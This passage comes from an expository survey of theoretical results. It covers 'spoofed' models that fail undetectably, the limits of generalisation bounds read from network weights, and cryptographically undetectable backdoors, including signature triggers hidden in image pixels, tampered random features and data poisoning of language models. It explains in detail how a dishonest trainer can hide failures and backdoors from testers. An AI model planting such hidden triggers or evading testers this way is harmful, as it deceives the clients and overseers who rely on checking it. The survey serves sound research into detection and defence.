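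Moitra and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that the trainer has more computing power than the tester, since not everyone has the means to train large models. The gap in the proof is much larger than any real one, though. At this size, a tester limited to n² steps can take about 4.3 billion, roughly enough to read the training set once. The trainer's search, as they describe it, takes at least n³⁶ steps, or more than 10¹⁷³. They wanted to prove that a polynomial-time trainer exists and did not try to make it fast, so a smaller exponent may well be possible.

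The proof also gives no guarantee at n = 65,536. Since ln(ln 65,536) is about 2.4, the list of short programs includes only those of one or two bits. The list would include a 100-bit program only once n had about 10⁴³ digits. The trainer could use a longer list, but to cover all programs of up to 100 bits it would have to try more than 10³⁰ of them. The percentages for the covered entries are correct at n = 65,536, but the theorem doesn't establish whether a real tester would be fooled at that size.

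### Time hierarchies and later work

The theorem is related to the *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It states that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. The proof lists all programs limited to n² steps and defines a problem whose answer on the i-th input is the opposite of the i-th program's output. No program on the list solves this problem, but a somewhat slower program can, by running the i-th program and reversing its output. The labels for the case of easy permanents refine this idea. They differ from every listed program's output on about half of all keys, whereas the classical proof needs only one difference per program.

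The classical proof fails for randomised programs, because a program that outputs 1 about half the time has no definite opposite. *Hierarchies for Semantic Classes* explains that an efficient randomised algorithm must have either a high or a low probability of accepting each input, and that no algorithm can decide whether a given program meets this condition. *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms and the Structure of Probabilistic Time* (Lu, Oliveira and Santhanam, 2021) describes a time hierarchy for such algorithms as still an open problem. Other researchers have proved one for algorithms that only need to be right on average, and one for algorithms that receive one extra bit of information for each input length. Spoofing needs only average-case hardness, because a tester who could label a few unusual inputs would gain very little.

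Lu and colleagues also constructed a pseudorandom generator that needs no unproven assumption. It can turn 256 random bits into 65,536, for example. Its output looks random to every tester within a fixed polynomial time limit, at infinitely many lengths, but the generator needs one extra bit of information for each length. Like the permanent, the problem it relies on has instances that reduce to smaller ones and hard instances that reduce to random ones. The generator doesn't directly give a simpler proof of weak spoofing, because a trainer who knew only the training examples would have to find the starting bits, and the number of possibilities grows faster than any polynomial.

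It also won't be easy to replace "infinitely many lengths" with "all large lengths". Lu and colleagues studied algorithms that estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 and nearly always give the same estimate for the same circuit. If a fast enough algorithm of this kind worked at all large lengths, it would give the first time hierarchy in which the problem is hard for randomised algorithms at every large length. The obstacle here is probably similar, although their result isn't about spoofing.

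No later paper seems to have strengthened or simplified the weak spoofing theorem, though sharper versions of hardness amplification exist. Jaiswal (2014), in *On Uniform Reductions between Direct Product and XOR Lemmas*, related the hardness of computing k values together to the hardness of computing their XOR, without changing k. Lanzenberger and Maurer (2021), in *Direct Product Hardness Amplification*, proved nearly optimal bounds with explicit numbers for a general class of problems. Guaranteeing that a spoofed table of a particular size fools a tester would require explicit bounds for every step of the proof, and none are known for the difficulty of permanents.

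## Can generalisation be read off a model's weights?

Dishonest companies are one reason to study spoofing, and Moitra and colleagues also give another. Many theorems about neural networks bound the generalisation error by a quantity that anyone can compute from the weights, usually a product with one factor per layer. Moitra and colleagues asked whether some efficiently computable function of the weights always controls the generalisation error. If one did, a tester would not need fresh data.

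### A bound made of layer norms

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed function to the results, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The *Frobenius norm* measures the size of such a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has the norm √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 5.

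Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, proved a bound that grows in proportion to

B × √d × (M₁ × M₂ × … × M_d) / √m

where m is the number of training examples, d the number of layers, M₁ to M_d the Frobenius norms of the layers, and B the greatest length of an input vector. It limits how much worse a network can do on new inputs than on the training examples, if a suitably smooth loss function measures its performance.

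A layer can increase the distance between two inputs by at most a factor equal to its norm, so the product of the norms limits how abruptly the network's output can change. To memorise random labels, a network often has to give opposite answers to similar inputs, which requires abrupt changes. If the product is small and there are many examples, no network within these limits can fit random labels well, so one that fits the real labels must have found a pattern in them.

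In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) instead use the *spectral norm* of each layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. They also use the *margin*, the amount by which the network's output for the correct label exceeds its highest output for any other label. They prove that the probability of mislabelling a new input is at most the share of training examples with a margin below some value γ, plus a term that grows with the product of these norms divided by γ and shrinks as the training set grows.

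With high probability over the choice of training examples, this holds for every network at once. It therefore holds even for a network that a dishonest trainer picked after seeing the examples, as long as the examples were drawn at random from the data distribution.

But the product of the layers' norms grows very quickly. For ten layers, 50,000 training examples and inputs of length 1, the bound that Golowich and colleagues prove, with its constants included, is about 0.02 if every layer has norm 1, but almost 22 if every layer has norm 2. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a limit of 22 is no help. Researchers call a bound *vacuous* if it allows the network to do no better than guessing.

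### What spoofing implies for such bounds

Suppose an efficient algorithm can compute a better bound from the model and the training set, and that for at least 95 per cent of training sets the bound is valid whatever model the trainer chooses. On the task with the signed inputs, a spoofed model has an error of 1/2, so its bound must be at least 1/2 for those training sets.

A tester could then compute the bound for a model and label the model "accurate" whenever the bound is below 1/2. Since no efficient tester can tell the two kinds of model apart, the bound can also be below 1/2 for only about 5 per cent of the accurate models. For the other 95 per cent, the bound is correct but useless, because it is at least 1/2 while their actual error is zero.

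The same is true of scores that come without a proof. Any efficiently computable score must have nearly the same distribution on accurate and spoofed models, so no threshold separates them.

The theorem is about programs, but it also applies to neural networks, because anyone can convert a circuit into an equivalent network. A tester who could tell the converted networks apart could also tell the programs apart by converting them first. The norm-based bounds fail on these networks because they would give extremely high values for both an accurate and a spoofed model. An AND gate, for example, becomes a neuron that adds its two inputs, each with weight 1, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. A layer of 100 such neurons has a Frobenius norm of at least √200, or about 14. For ten such layers, the product of the norms is at least 3.2 × 10¹¹, and an obfuscated program would need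 far more layers.

Without any cryptographic assumption, the theorem on weak spoofing rules out bounds that can be computed in a fixed polynomial number of steps, such as a product of layer norms, though its guarantee is weaker. For any such time limit, there is a task on which a bound with 95 per cent validity must be near 1/2 or higher for at least about 61 per cent of the accurate models, at infinitely many input lengths.

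However, neither theorem rules out a small bound for the networks that ordinary training produces. A small bound would be useful evidence even from a dishonest trainer, because a valid bound is almost never small for a spoofed model. An honest trainer could look for an accurate network with a small bound and publish the bound as evidence that the network generalises. Spoofing implies only that some accurate models can't be certified in this way.

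### Limits that more computing time would not remove

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved a limit on such bounds that does not depend on computing time. It applies to any rule that estimates a model's generalisation error from the model and its training set. The *VC dimension* of a class of models is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. If the training set is no larger than half the VC dimension, every such rule is off by at least about 1/8 for some data distribution and learning algorithm.

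Suppose a class of networks can label 1,000 images in every possible way, and coin tosses determine the correct labels. The training set contains 500 of the images. In one case, the trainer happens to release the network that labels every image correctly, so its error is 0. In the other, the network is right on the training set but labels the remaining images by new coin tosses, so its error is about 1/4. In both cases, the tester sees labels that agree with the training set and look random elsewhere. The tester can't do better than to estimate an error of 1/8, which is off by about 1/8 in either case.

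Here the tester lacks information, since he can infer nothing about the other labels from the ones he knows. Unlimited computing time would not help him. The trainer doesn't need to hide anything, because the tester would learn no more from a plain table of labels. If he knew the correct labels of the 1,000 images, he could measure the error exactly. On the task with signed inputs, by contrast, he knows the labels and lacks only computing time.

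Gastpar and colleagues proved that also taking the learning algorithm into account is still not enough. They illustrated this with *parity functions*, which return the XOR of a fixed selection of the input bits. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned parity function has an error of either 0 or 1/2, the same two values as in strong spoofing.

If there are fewer training examples than input bits, several parity functions fit them. An algorithm that is biased towards some of these functions does well if the correct function is among them. But if the correct function is another that agrees with one of them on the training set, the algorithm may return the wrong function, and the mistake can't be detected from the data. For a natural class of such algorithms, any estimate of the error is off by at least 1/4 with a probability of at least 14 per cent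 for some parity functions.

Gastpar and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a bound should state for which data distributions or learning algorithms it is tight. A tester who distrusts the trainer can only use assumptions about the data distribution, because the tester doesn't know which algorithm the trainer used. They acknowledge that other researchers may disagree. It is debatable which published bounds their theorems cover, and a bound that is loose in some cases may still be tight in the cases people care about.

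### Measures on honestly trained networks

Bartlett and colleagues had some early success in 2017. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, once with the real labels and once with random ones. The product of spectral norms closely followed the difference between test and training error. Adjusting for the margin also removed a misleading rise in the product during training. But they compared only a few networks, and these generalised very differently because of the random labels.

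Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, and trained a network for each of the 2,187 combinations. They stopped training each network at about the same low loss on the training set, so that this loss could not be used to predict how well the network generalised. Including repeat runs and a second collection of images, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

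They then computed about 40 measures for each network and checked whether each measure ranked the networks in the same order as the *generalisation gap*, the difference between the error on new images and the error on the training set. The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders agree on every pair of networks, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree on half. The last column of the table converts it into the share of pairs in the right order.

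| Measure | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | 23% |
| Frobenius norm of all weights | 0.073 | 54% |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 69% |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of the weights | 0.484 | 74% |
| True gap with a small random error added | 0.714 | 86% |

The *path norm* multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output, then adds up these products over all paths. *Sharpness* describes how small a change to the weights is enough to cause mistakes on the training set. Sharpness measures were the most successful kind, but they still put about a quarter of all pairs in the wrong order.

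The bound based on spectral norms ranked networks far worse than chance. The bound is a product with more factors for deeper networks, but deeper networks generalised better in this experiment. Reversing the ranking would put 77 per cent of pairs in the right order, mostly because the bound reflects depth, which a tester can already see. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that reflected depth perfectly and was otherwise random would reach a correlation of 0.362, almost as high as the path norm's.

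An average over thousands of networks can also hide systematic failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) used 1.6 million comparisons to test 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues. Each measure had at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the change in generalisation in the wrong direction.

### Judging a network from its weights alone

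In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) analysed hundreds of published networks without any training or test data, and compared the results with the accuracies others had reported. Besides norms, they used a measure from statistical physics. Each layer stretches its inputs by different factors in different directions, and in well-trained networks the squares of these factors roughly follow a power law, in which values of size λ occur with a frequency proportional to λ^−α. According to the theory they use, a smaller α indicates a better network.

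Among well-trained image networks, the average spectral norm (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in accuracy across six networks of the VGG family and 74 per cent across nineteen of the ResNet family. A measure that combines the norm with α accounted for 89 per cent in the ResNet family. However, networks within a family often differ mainly in depth. In some other families the spectral norm was unrelated to accuracy or had the opposite relationship to the one expected, and Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing different architectures.

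The norms also failed on badly trained networks, the ones a tester most needs to recognise. OpenAI's first GPT model has the same architecture as the later GPT2-small, but Martin and colleagues describe it as poorly trained because of deficient data. Smaller norms are supposed to indicate a better network, yet GPT's average logarithmic spectral norm is 1.72, against 2.54 for GPT2-small. The exponents were more informative, since many of GPT's were unusually large.

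*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) reports better results with predictors that learn from examples. It uses a collection of 120,000 small image networks trained on four datasets. From simple statistics of the weights, the predictors ranked networks by accuracy with an R² above 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. They could also rank networks trained on a dataset they had no access to.

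These results don't contradict the spoofing theorem, because nobody had built the networks to deceive a tester. Martin and colleagues object to the common view that one can say nothing about a model's quality without data, but they concede that it may be true in the worst case, which the spoofing theorem covers. A predictor can still help sort honestly trained models. But a dishonest trainer who knew which statistics the predictor uses could try to adjust them, and the predictor's success on honestly trained networks is no evidence that this would be difficult.

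### How the measures stand in 2025 and 2026

Since then, researchers have become more sceptical of measures computed from trained weights. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many of them are fragile: small changes in training can alter them enormously but hardly affect the network's accuracy. They trained ResNet-50, an image network, on pictures of clothing, with training sets of different sizes. With one common training algorithm, the path norm, one such measure, started at around 100,000 and fell as the training set grew. With another, it was around 0.1 and went up and down. When they cut the second algorithm's learning rate to a tenth, the path norm started at between 100,000 and a million and then fell by a factor of about 10,000. The test error was similar in all three cases.

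This fragility arises partly because many modern networks contain normalisation steps that cancel out the overall size of the weights before them. Multiplying those weights by 1,000, or by a thousandth, leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Zhang and Louis use this fact to make the weight norms arbitrarily large. A dishonest trainer who expects the tester to look at the raw size of such weights can likewise set it to whatever the tester hopes to see.

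Another bound, based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set, did much better in their tests. It correctly ranked three sets of images by difficulty and tracked the fall in error as the training set grew. Computing it requires the architecture and the training data, but not the trained weights. It is no use against spoofing, because it would give the same value for a good and a bad network that share both.

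*Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous, sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation, and in other cases impossible to compute. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which aims to give useful bounds for trained networks without modifying them, also calls most norm-based bounds vacuous. So a tester can't expect even an honest trainer to supply a small, valid norm-based bound, though one would reassure him.

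### Networks trained to generalise badly

Would the measures at least expose an ordinary network that somebody had deliberately made bad? Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, produced such networks by a simple method:

1. Make several copies of every training image, black out a random selection of pixels in each copy, and give each copy a random label.
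2. Train the network until it has memorised these labels.
3. Continue training on the original images with their correct labels, until the network gets all of them right.

The experiment used four common architectures and four sets of images. On CIFAR-10, the network ResNet18 reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set but only 56.0 per cent on test images. When trained without the first two steps, the same network also got every training image right and reached 84.8 per cent on the test images. On a version with 100 classes, the first two steps reduced test accuracy by up to 40 per cent.

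The last step moved ResNet18's weights by only about 0.2 times their final size, compared with about 0.95 times for training from an ordinary random start. The training algorithm apparently corrected the mistakes on the training images but left much of the memorised nonsense in place.

These networks are bad, but not as bad as spoofed models. Guessing among ten classes gives an accuracy of 10 per cent, so a network with 56 per cent has learned a good deal. A trainer with many other images could probably lower the accuracy further by training the network to mislabel those too.

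Simple measures do distinguish the bad networks that Liu and colleagues made from good ones. For ResNet50, all three norms they computed were larger in the bad networks than in networks trained the same way from a random start. The bad networks were also easier to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the test images. But this comparison requires a good network from the same training procedure. In Zhang and Louis's experiments, the path norm varied so much between ordinary training procedures that a tester with a single network might not know whether its norm is suspiciously large.

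The trainer could try to hide the damage by keeping the weights small, but with this method that seems to undo much of the damage. When Liu and colleagues added a standard penalty on large weights in the last step, the bad ResNet18's test accuracy rose from 56.0 to 83.2 per cent. When they also used momentum and random crops and flips of the images, as practitioners usually do, it reached 95.3 per cent, the same as from a random start. However, they were investigating why ordinary training works so well, not trying to make a bad network that looks good. A trainer who optimised for both might do better.

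Liu and colleagues also proved nothing about detection. Their experiments do not rule out that a tester could find other traces of the random labels when the norms no longer help. The spoofing theorem does rule this out, but only for obfuscated programs. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Moitra and colleagues proved that an ordinary network can fail on new inputs in a way no efficient tester can detect. Cryptographers have proved comparable results for backdoors in certain trained networks, but those backdoors affect very few inputs.

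## How spoofing differs from backdoors that change almost no inputs

A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows a secret change a model's output. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine that the outside firm that built the bank's loan classifier also sells a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells applicants how to alter a few details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the classifier approves the loan. The classifier treats all other applications normally, so the bank finds nothing wrong when it tests the classifier on held-out applications. Unlike a spoofed model, this classifier is as accurate as it seems. But its builder can hide the backdoor with the same tool that protects a spoofed model, a signature that anyone can check but only the key holder can produce.

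### A signature check beside the classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler mechanism. The trainer divides the coordinates of the input into n groups and picks a secret bit for each group. A small circuit next to the classifier counts the non-negative coordinates in each group. If the count is odd in every group whose secret bit is 1 and even in every other group, the circuit overrides the classifier and returns the label indicated by the sign of one particular coordinate. A given input passes this test by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but someone who knows the secret bits can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one coordinate per group. Because the secret bits are in the code, a tester who reads it can find the backdoor and use it.

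Replacing the secret bits with a signature scheme prevents him from using it. The new model treats its input as three parts: a message w, a single bit y and a string σ. It then works as follows:

1. Check with a built-in public key whether σ is a valid signature on w and y.
2. If it is, return the label that y specifies.
3. If it isn't, return the original classifier's answer.

To control the output for a given input, the key holder sets y to the label he wants, signs w and y, and replaces σ with the signature. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 brightness values from 0 to 255. A 512-bit signature and the bit y fit into the lowest bits of 513 of these values, changing each by at most one brightness level, which nobody would see.

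A tester with black-box access can't distinguish this model from the original classifier. To find an input on which the two differ, the tester would have to forge a signature. Seeing many triggered inputs would not help the tester create a new one, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call *non-replicability*. The construction works for any classifier and needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Assuming that these exist is weaker than assuming that unique signatures exist, as strong spoofing requires.

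A tester with white-box access, however, can read the signature check in the code. He still can't trigger the backdoor, but he knows it is there. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the check in this construction. They show that certain lattice-based signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep. Such a check might be less conspicuous inside a large network, but they don't claim to have proved that a tester would overlook it.

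### Why the changed inputs must be rare

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient tester can distinguish the trainer's model from one that a specified honest training procedure would have produced. This limits how many inputs the backdoor can affect. Suppose honest training gives an error rate of 5 per cent and mislabelled triggered inputs would raise it to 6 per cent. A tester with 10,000 fresh examples would expect 600 mistakes instead of 500, while chance typically shifts the count by only about 22. Detecting one extra mistake per million inputs would take a few hundred billion examples, but that number is still polynomial in the theoretical sense, so the tester would count as efficient. If the honest procedure produces accurate models, triggered inputs can therefore make up only a negligible share of the data distribution.

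This reasoning assumes that the tester can get fresh data, which he can't do in strong spoofing. Goldwasser and colleagues require a signature only on the rare inputs that trigger the backdoor, whereas Moitra and colleagues put signatures into every valid input. In both cases, the tester would have to forge a signature to see the model fail. But in the spoofing task he would have to forge one to test the model on any new valid input, so the model can fail on half of them without being caught.

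Kalavasis and colleagues describe the inputs that a backdoor changes as "essentially measure zero". A set has measure zero only if its probability is exactly zero, as it is for a single point on a continuous line. When the set of possible inputs is finite, every input that the distribution can produce has a positive probability, so a backdoor affects a set of measure zero only if the distribution never produces a triggered input. If the lowest bits of a photograph are random and each message has one valid signature, a photograph contains a valid signature by accident with probability 2⁻⁵¹², or about 10⁻¹⁵⁴. This is too small for anyone ever to see it happen, but it is not zero. The probability is also positive for real-valued inputs, because fixing 512 binary digits leaves a set of measure 2⁻⁵¹².

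It is more accurate to say that these backdoors change a negligible share of inputs than "almost no inputs", because the number of triggered inputs is enormous. There is roughly one triggered photograph for each possible setting of the bits outside the trigger, so practically every picture anyone might take has a nearly identical triggered version.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a backdoor that remains undetectable with white-box access. It applies to *random Fourier features*, a training method that produces a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron in this layer has a vector g of random numbers and a random shift b. For an input x, it outputs the cosine of 2π(g·x + b), where g·x is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. Training keeps g and b fixed and only finds a weight for each neuron. The sign of the weighted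 sum of the neurons' outputs determines the label.

The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector k, draws every g so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus one half, and does everything else honestly. Adding k to an input moves each cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. Suppose two neurons each have weight 1, and for some input g·x + b is 0.1 for one and 0.3 for the other. The cosines are about 0.81 and −0.31, so the sum is 0.5 and the label is positive. If g·k is 2.5 for the first neuron and −1.5 for the second, adding k changes the cosines to −0.81 and 0.31, so the sum becomes −0.5 and the label becomes negative.

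The tester sees all the vectors g. They lie in thin parallel layers, so cryptographers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". He would notice the layers immediately if he knew the direction of k. Without it, he can't efficiently distinguish the vectors from ordinary random ones, provided that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case even for quantum computers. The weights don't help him, because the same training procedure would be used to compute them from ordinary random vectors. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for networks that replace negative numbers with zero instead of taking cosines, whose security depends on a different assumption.

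A client could therefore specify the training data and the algorithm, demand proof that the trainer used both as specified, and still receive a model with a backdoor. To prevent this, the client would also have to control the random numbers the algorithm uses.

This backdoor reverses the label of practically every input. If x and x + k were equally likely under the data distribution and had the same correct label, the model would be right on exactly one of them, so its accuracy would be one half, as in spoofing. A model with this backdoor can be accurate only because real data rarely contain both x and x + k with the same correct label.

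Anyone who obtains one triggered input and its original can subtract them to find k, so this backdoor is replicable, unlike the one with signatures. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, raise a more serious objection, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. An efficient attacker without the key can produce adversarial inputs that are, by their measure, stronger than the key holder's. The backdoor would still be undetectable, but knowing the key would give the trainer no advantage.

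Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, programmed the construction with two standard Python libraries. They compared the weights and outputs of the backdoored models with those of clean models and found no evidence of a detectable difference, though other tests might have found one. The claim that no efficient test can succeed rests on Goldwasser and colleagues' proof and on the hardness of the lattice problems, which Collins and colleagues did not try to reproduce.

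### Backdoors inside obfuscated models

A trainer might also want to hide the signature check by obfuscating the whole model. Goldwasser and colleagues considered this in 2022 and concluded that the guarantees of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) were not strong enough. Those guarantees only cover programs that agree on every input, but a backdoored model and a clean one differ on the triggered inputs. Ordinary training also doesn't produce obfuscated models, so the obfuscation alone would expose the trainer.

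Kalavasis and colleagues remove the second obstacle by assuming that honest trainers obfuscate their models too. A standard argument with a pseudorandom generator can overcome the other one. Suppose the generator turns 100 secret random bits into 200 bits that look like coin tosses:

1. Start with the honest model, padded and obfuscated.
2. Before obfuscating, add a check that applies the generator to certain bits of the input and compares the result with a fixed string of 200 real coin tosses. If they match, the check takes over the output. The generator has at most 2¹⁰⁰ possible results, so almost certainly none of them matches. The model then computes the same function as before, and iO hides the addition.
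3. Replace the coin tosses with the generator's result for a secret string s. An efficient tester can't notice the change, because this result looks random. But inputs that contain s now pass the check.

One triggered input would reveal s, but someone who has seen s still can't trigger other inputs if the check also requires a valid signature on the rest of the input. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist, any training procedure that ends with obfuscation has a non-replicable backdoor that no efficient tester can detect with white-box access. They extend the method to language models by also assuming a suitable way to hide messages in ordinary text.

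The argument with the generator takes only three programs, while the proof for spoofing may need a chain of more than a million. This is because a trainer who plants a backdoor can choose which inputs to change and put them all behind one secret string. A spoofed model has to fail on half of the inputs that the task supplies, and these carry many different signatures.

### Hiding one input and hiding half of them

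In Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, the defender has an easier task, because he receives a particular input and only has to decide whether it triggers a backdoor. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a data distribution and a function f.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker writes a function f* that gives a different answer from f on the trigger and agrees with f on almost all other inputs.
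4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

It matters that the attacker chooses f before learning the trigger. If the attacker knew the trigger in advance, it could choose an f that returns 1 only on the trigger, and an f* that returns 1 only on some other random input. In either case, the defender would get a function that returns 1 at a single random point, together with an unrelated input on which the function returns 0 (almost certainly, in the case of f). The defender could then do no better than guess, even though f and f* are extremely simple functions.

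Christiano and colleagues prove that if iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender facing an attacker who may use any polynomial-size program can do noticeably better than guessing. This holds even if f* differs from f on just one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs.

The attacker uses a *puncturable pseudorandom function*. A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and its outputs look random to anyone without the key. In the standard construction, the key is a random string at the top of a binary tree. A generator turns it into two strings, turns each of those into two more, and so on down to one string for each input, which supplies the output. *Puncturing* the key at an input means replacing it with strings from which one can compute every output except the one for that input. With three-bit inputs, for example, a key punctured at 101 consists of the strings at the branches 0, 11 and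 100, which lead to the other seven inputs but not to 101.

The function f is an obfuscated program that contains the full key, and f* is one that contains the key punctured at the trigger, together with the wrong answer for the trigger. The proof uses an intermediate program that contains the punctured key and the right answer. This program computes the same function as f, so iO makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in the stored answer. To someone who has only the punctured key, the right answer and its opposite are both indistinguishable from a random bit, and therefore from each other.

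The defender in this game has the one input on which f* is wrong but can't tell what the right answer is. In strong spoofing, the tester knows the right answer is always 1 but can't produce an input on which the model is wrong.

Puncturing can also hide errors on half of all inputs if the trainer knows the key. Suppose a pseudorandom function supplies the correct labels for a task in which anyone can make inputs. The trainer could release an obfuscated program that computes this function, or one that stores the correct training labels and computes the function with a different random key for all other inputs. The second program is wrong on about half of the inputs outside the training set. If the trainer punctures each key at the training inputs, the same argument shows that no efficient tester can distinguish the two programs. With either program, the tester sees stored labels that look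 like coin tosses and a function that looks random everywhere else.

This isn't strong spoofing, though, because strong spoofing requires that the trainer be able to build the accurate model from labelled examples alone, which nobody can do efficiently for a pseudorandom function. Signed inputs let Moitra and colleagues use a task that is trivial to learn and still prevent the tester from finding a mistake.

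### Backdoors that unlimited computing time does not reveal

All the backdoors above rely on the tester's limited computing time. Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor for deep networks that even a tester with unlimited time can't reliably detect. Their construction requires the first layer to multiply the input by a fixed random matrix that compresses it into far fewer numbers. The input must consist of whole numbers from a limited range. The later layers must neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between the inputs they receive.

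This backdoor is a vector z of whole numbers that the matrix maps almost to zero. Adding z to any input hardly changes the network's output, so the trainer can produce two different inputs with nearly the same output, but the backdoor doesn't reverse labels. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that someone could use such pairs to create false positives or false negatives in sensitive systems. They prove that under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient attacker without z can find pairs whose outputs are anywhere near as close.

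A tester with unlimited time could find z by trying every possible vector, but finding it would not show that the network was backdoored. An honestly drawn matrix also maps some whole-number vectors almost to zero, because there are so many such vectors and so few numbers in the compressed output. Planting one therefore hardly changes the distribution of the matrix. The statistical distance between the backdoored and the honest networks is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses n = 10,000 numbers into m = 100, this bound is 0.1, and the best possible tester would be right at most about 55 per cent of the time. That is below the two-thirds allowed in the definition of strong spoofing, but a distance of 0.1 is far from negligible.

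If the tester knows the correct labels for a task, a search through all valid inputs would reveal a spoofed model's mistakes, which an accurate model would not make. A backdoor can go undetected in such a search because honest networks have the same weakness.

The proof covers the backdoor's undetectability and strength. Bogdanov and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment with pictures of clothing, in which they altered a picture of an ankle boot. The network's outputs for the original and the altered picture were much closer than those for two random pictures of ankle boots. The experiment shows that one can build the backdoor, but only the proof gives evidence that nobody else can find such pairs.

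### Secrets in trained image classifiers

Most people who download a model get a trained network with no fixed random layer. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into such networks by changing some weights in the last layers. The "sparse" in their attack's name, Sparse Backdoor, describes the secret directions along which they change the weights, not the share of inputs affected. For example, if a layer receives 512 numbers, the secret direction involves only 22 of them.

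A faint pattern added to an image produces a signal along the secret direction. The altered weights pass this signal from layer to layer until the network chooses the attacker's class. To hide the changes, Choudhary and colleagues add random noise to the same weights. They prove that telling this network apart from one with only the noise is at least as hard as *sparse PCA*. That problem is to decide whether random data vary slightly more along some unknown direction with few non-zero entries. Many researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve it for the problem sizes used here.

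The theorem thus compares the backdoored network with a noisy copy of the original, not with the original itself or a typical ordinarily trained network. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is enough, because the noise leaves the network's predictions practically unchanged and any detector that flagged the noisy copy would be flagging a model with no backdoor. But a platform could reject all networks with such noise if it could recognise them, just as a tester could reject all obfuscated programs. The theorem also guarantees only that the tester's advantage shrinks to zero as the layers get wider, not that it becomes negligible in the cryptographic sense.

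Whether the backdoor works, and how much accuracy it costs, are matters of experiment. Choudhary and colleagues tried three architectures on three sets of images:

| Network and images | Accuracy before | Accuracy with backdoor | Triggered images put in the attacker's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
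| ResNet-18, house numbers | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |

Three existing detection programs did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Simply measuring accuracy on fresh images would often have worked. Noise alone reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, while the backdoor reduced it by 9.1 points for ResNet-18 on house numbers. On 1,000 fresh images, a tester would expect about 57 mistakes from the noisy copy and 148 from the average backdoored network. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about ever wider layers, but the guarantee is of little use for that network at its actual size. The backdoor in the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 comes much closer to leaving ordinary inputs unaffected.

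### What poisoned labels cannot do

In all these constructions, the trainer writes the program, changes the weights or controls the random numbers. Many attackers have less control. In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds examples to the training data and relies on ordinary training to create the backdoor. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker can't install a trigger rule that works like a digital signature, where the attacker can recognise triggers but nobody else can work out the rule.

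Suppose that information about the secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples, which indicate whether each input is a trigger. If training on these examples produces a working backdoor, the training procedure has learned the rule from them. A defender with equally many labelled examples can then learn the rule too, by running the same procedure and observing which inputs activate the resulting backdoor. Training therefore can't install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn from examples.

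Kaneko proves this for polynomial-time training, and experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters agree with the result. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret key was a single position in the text, and both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

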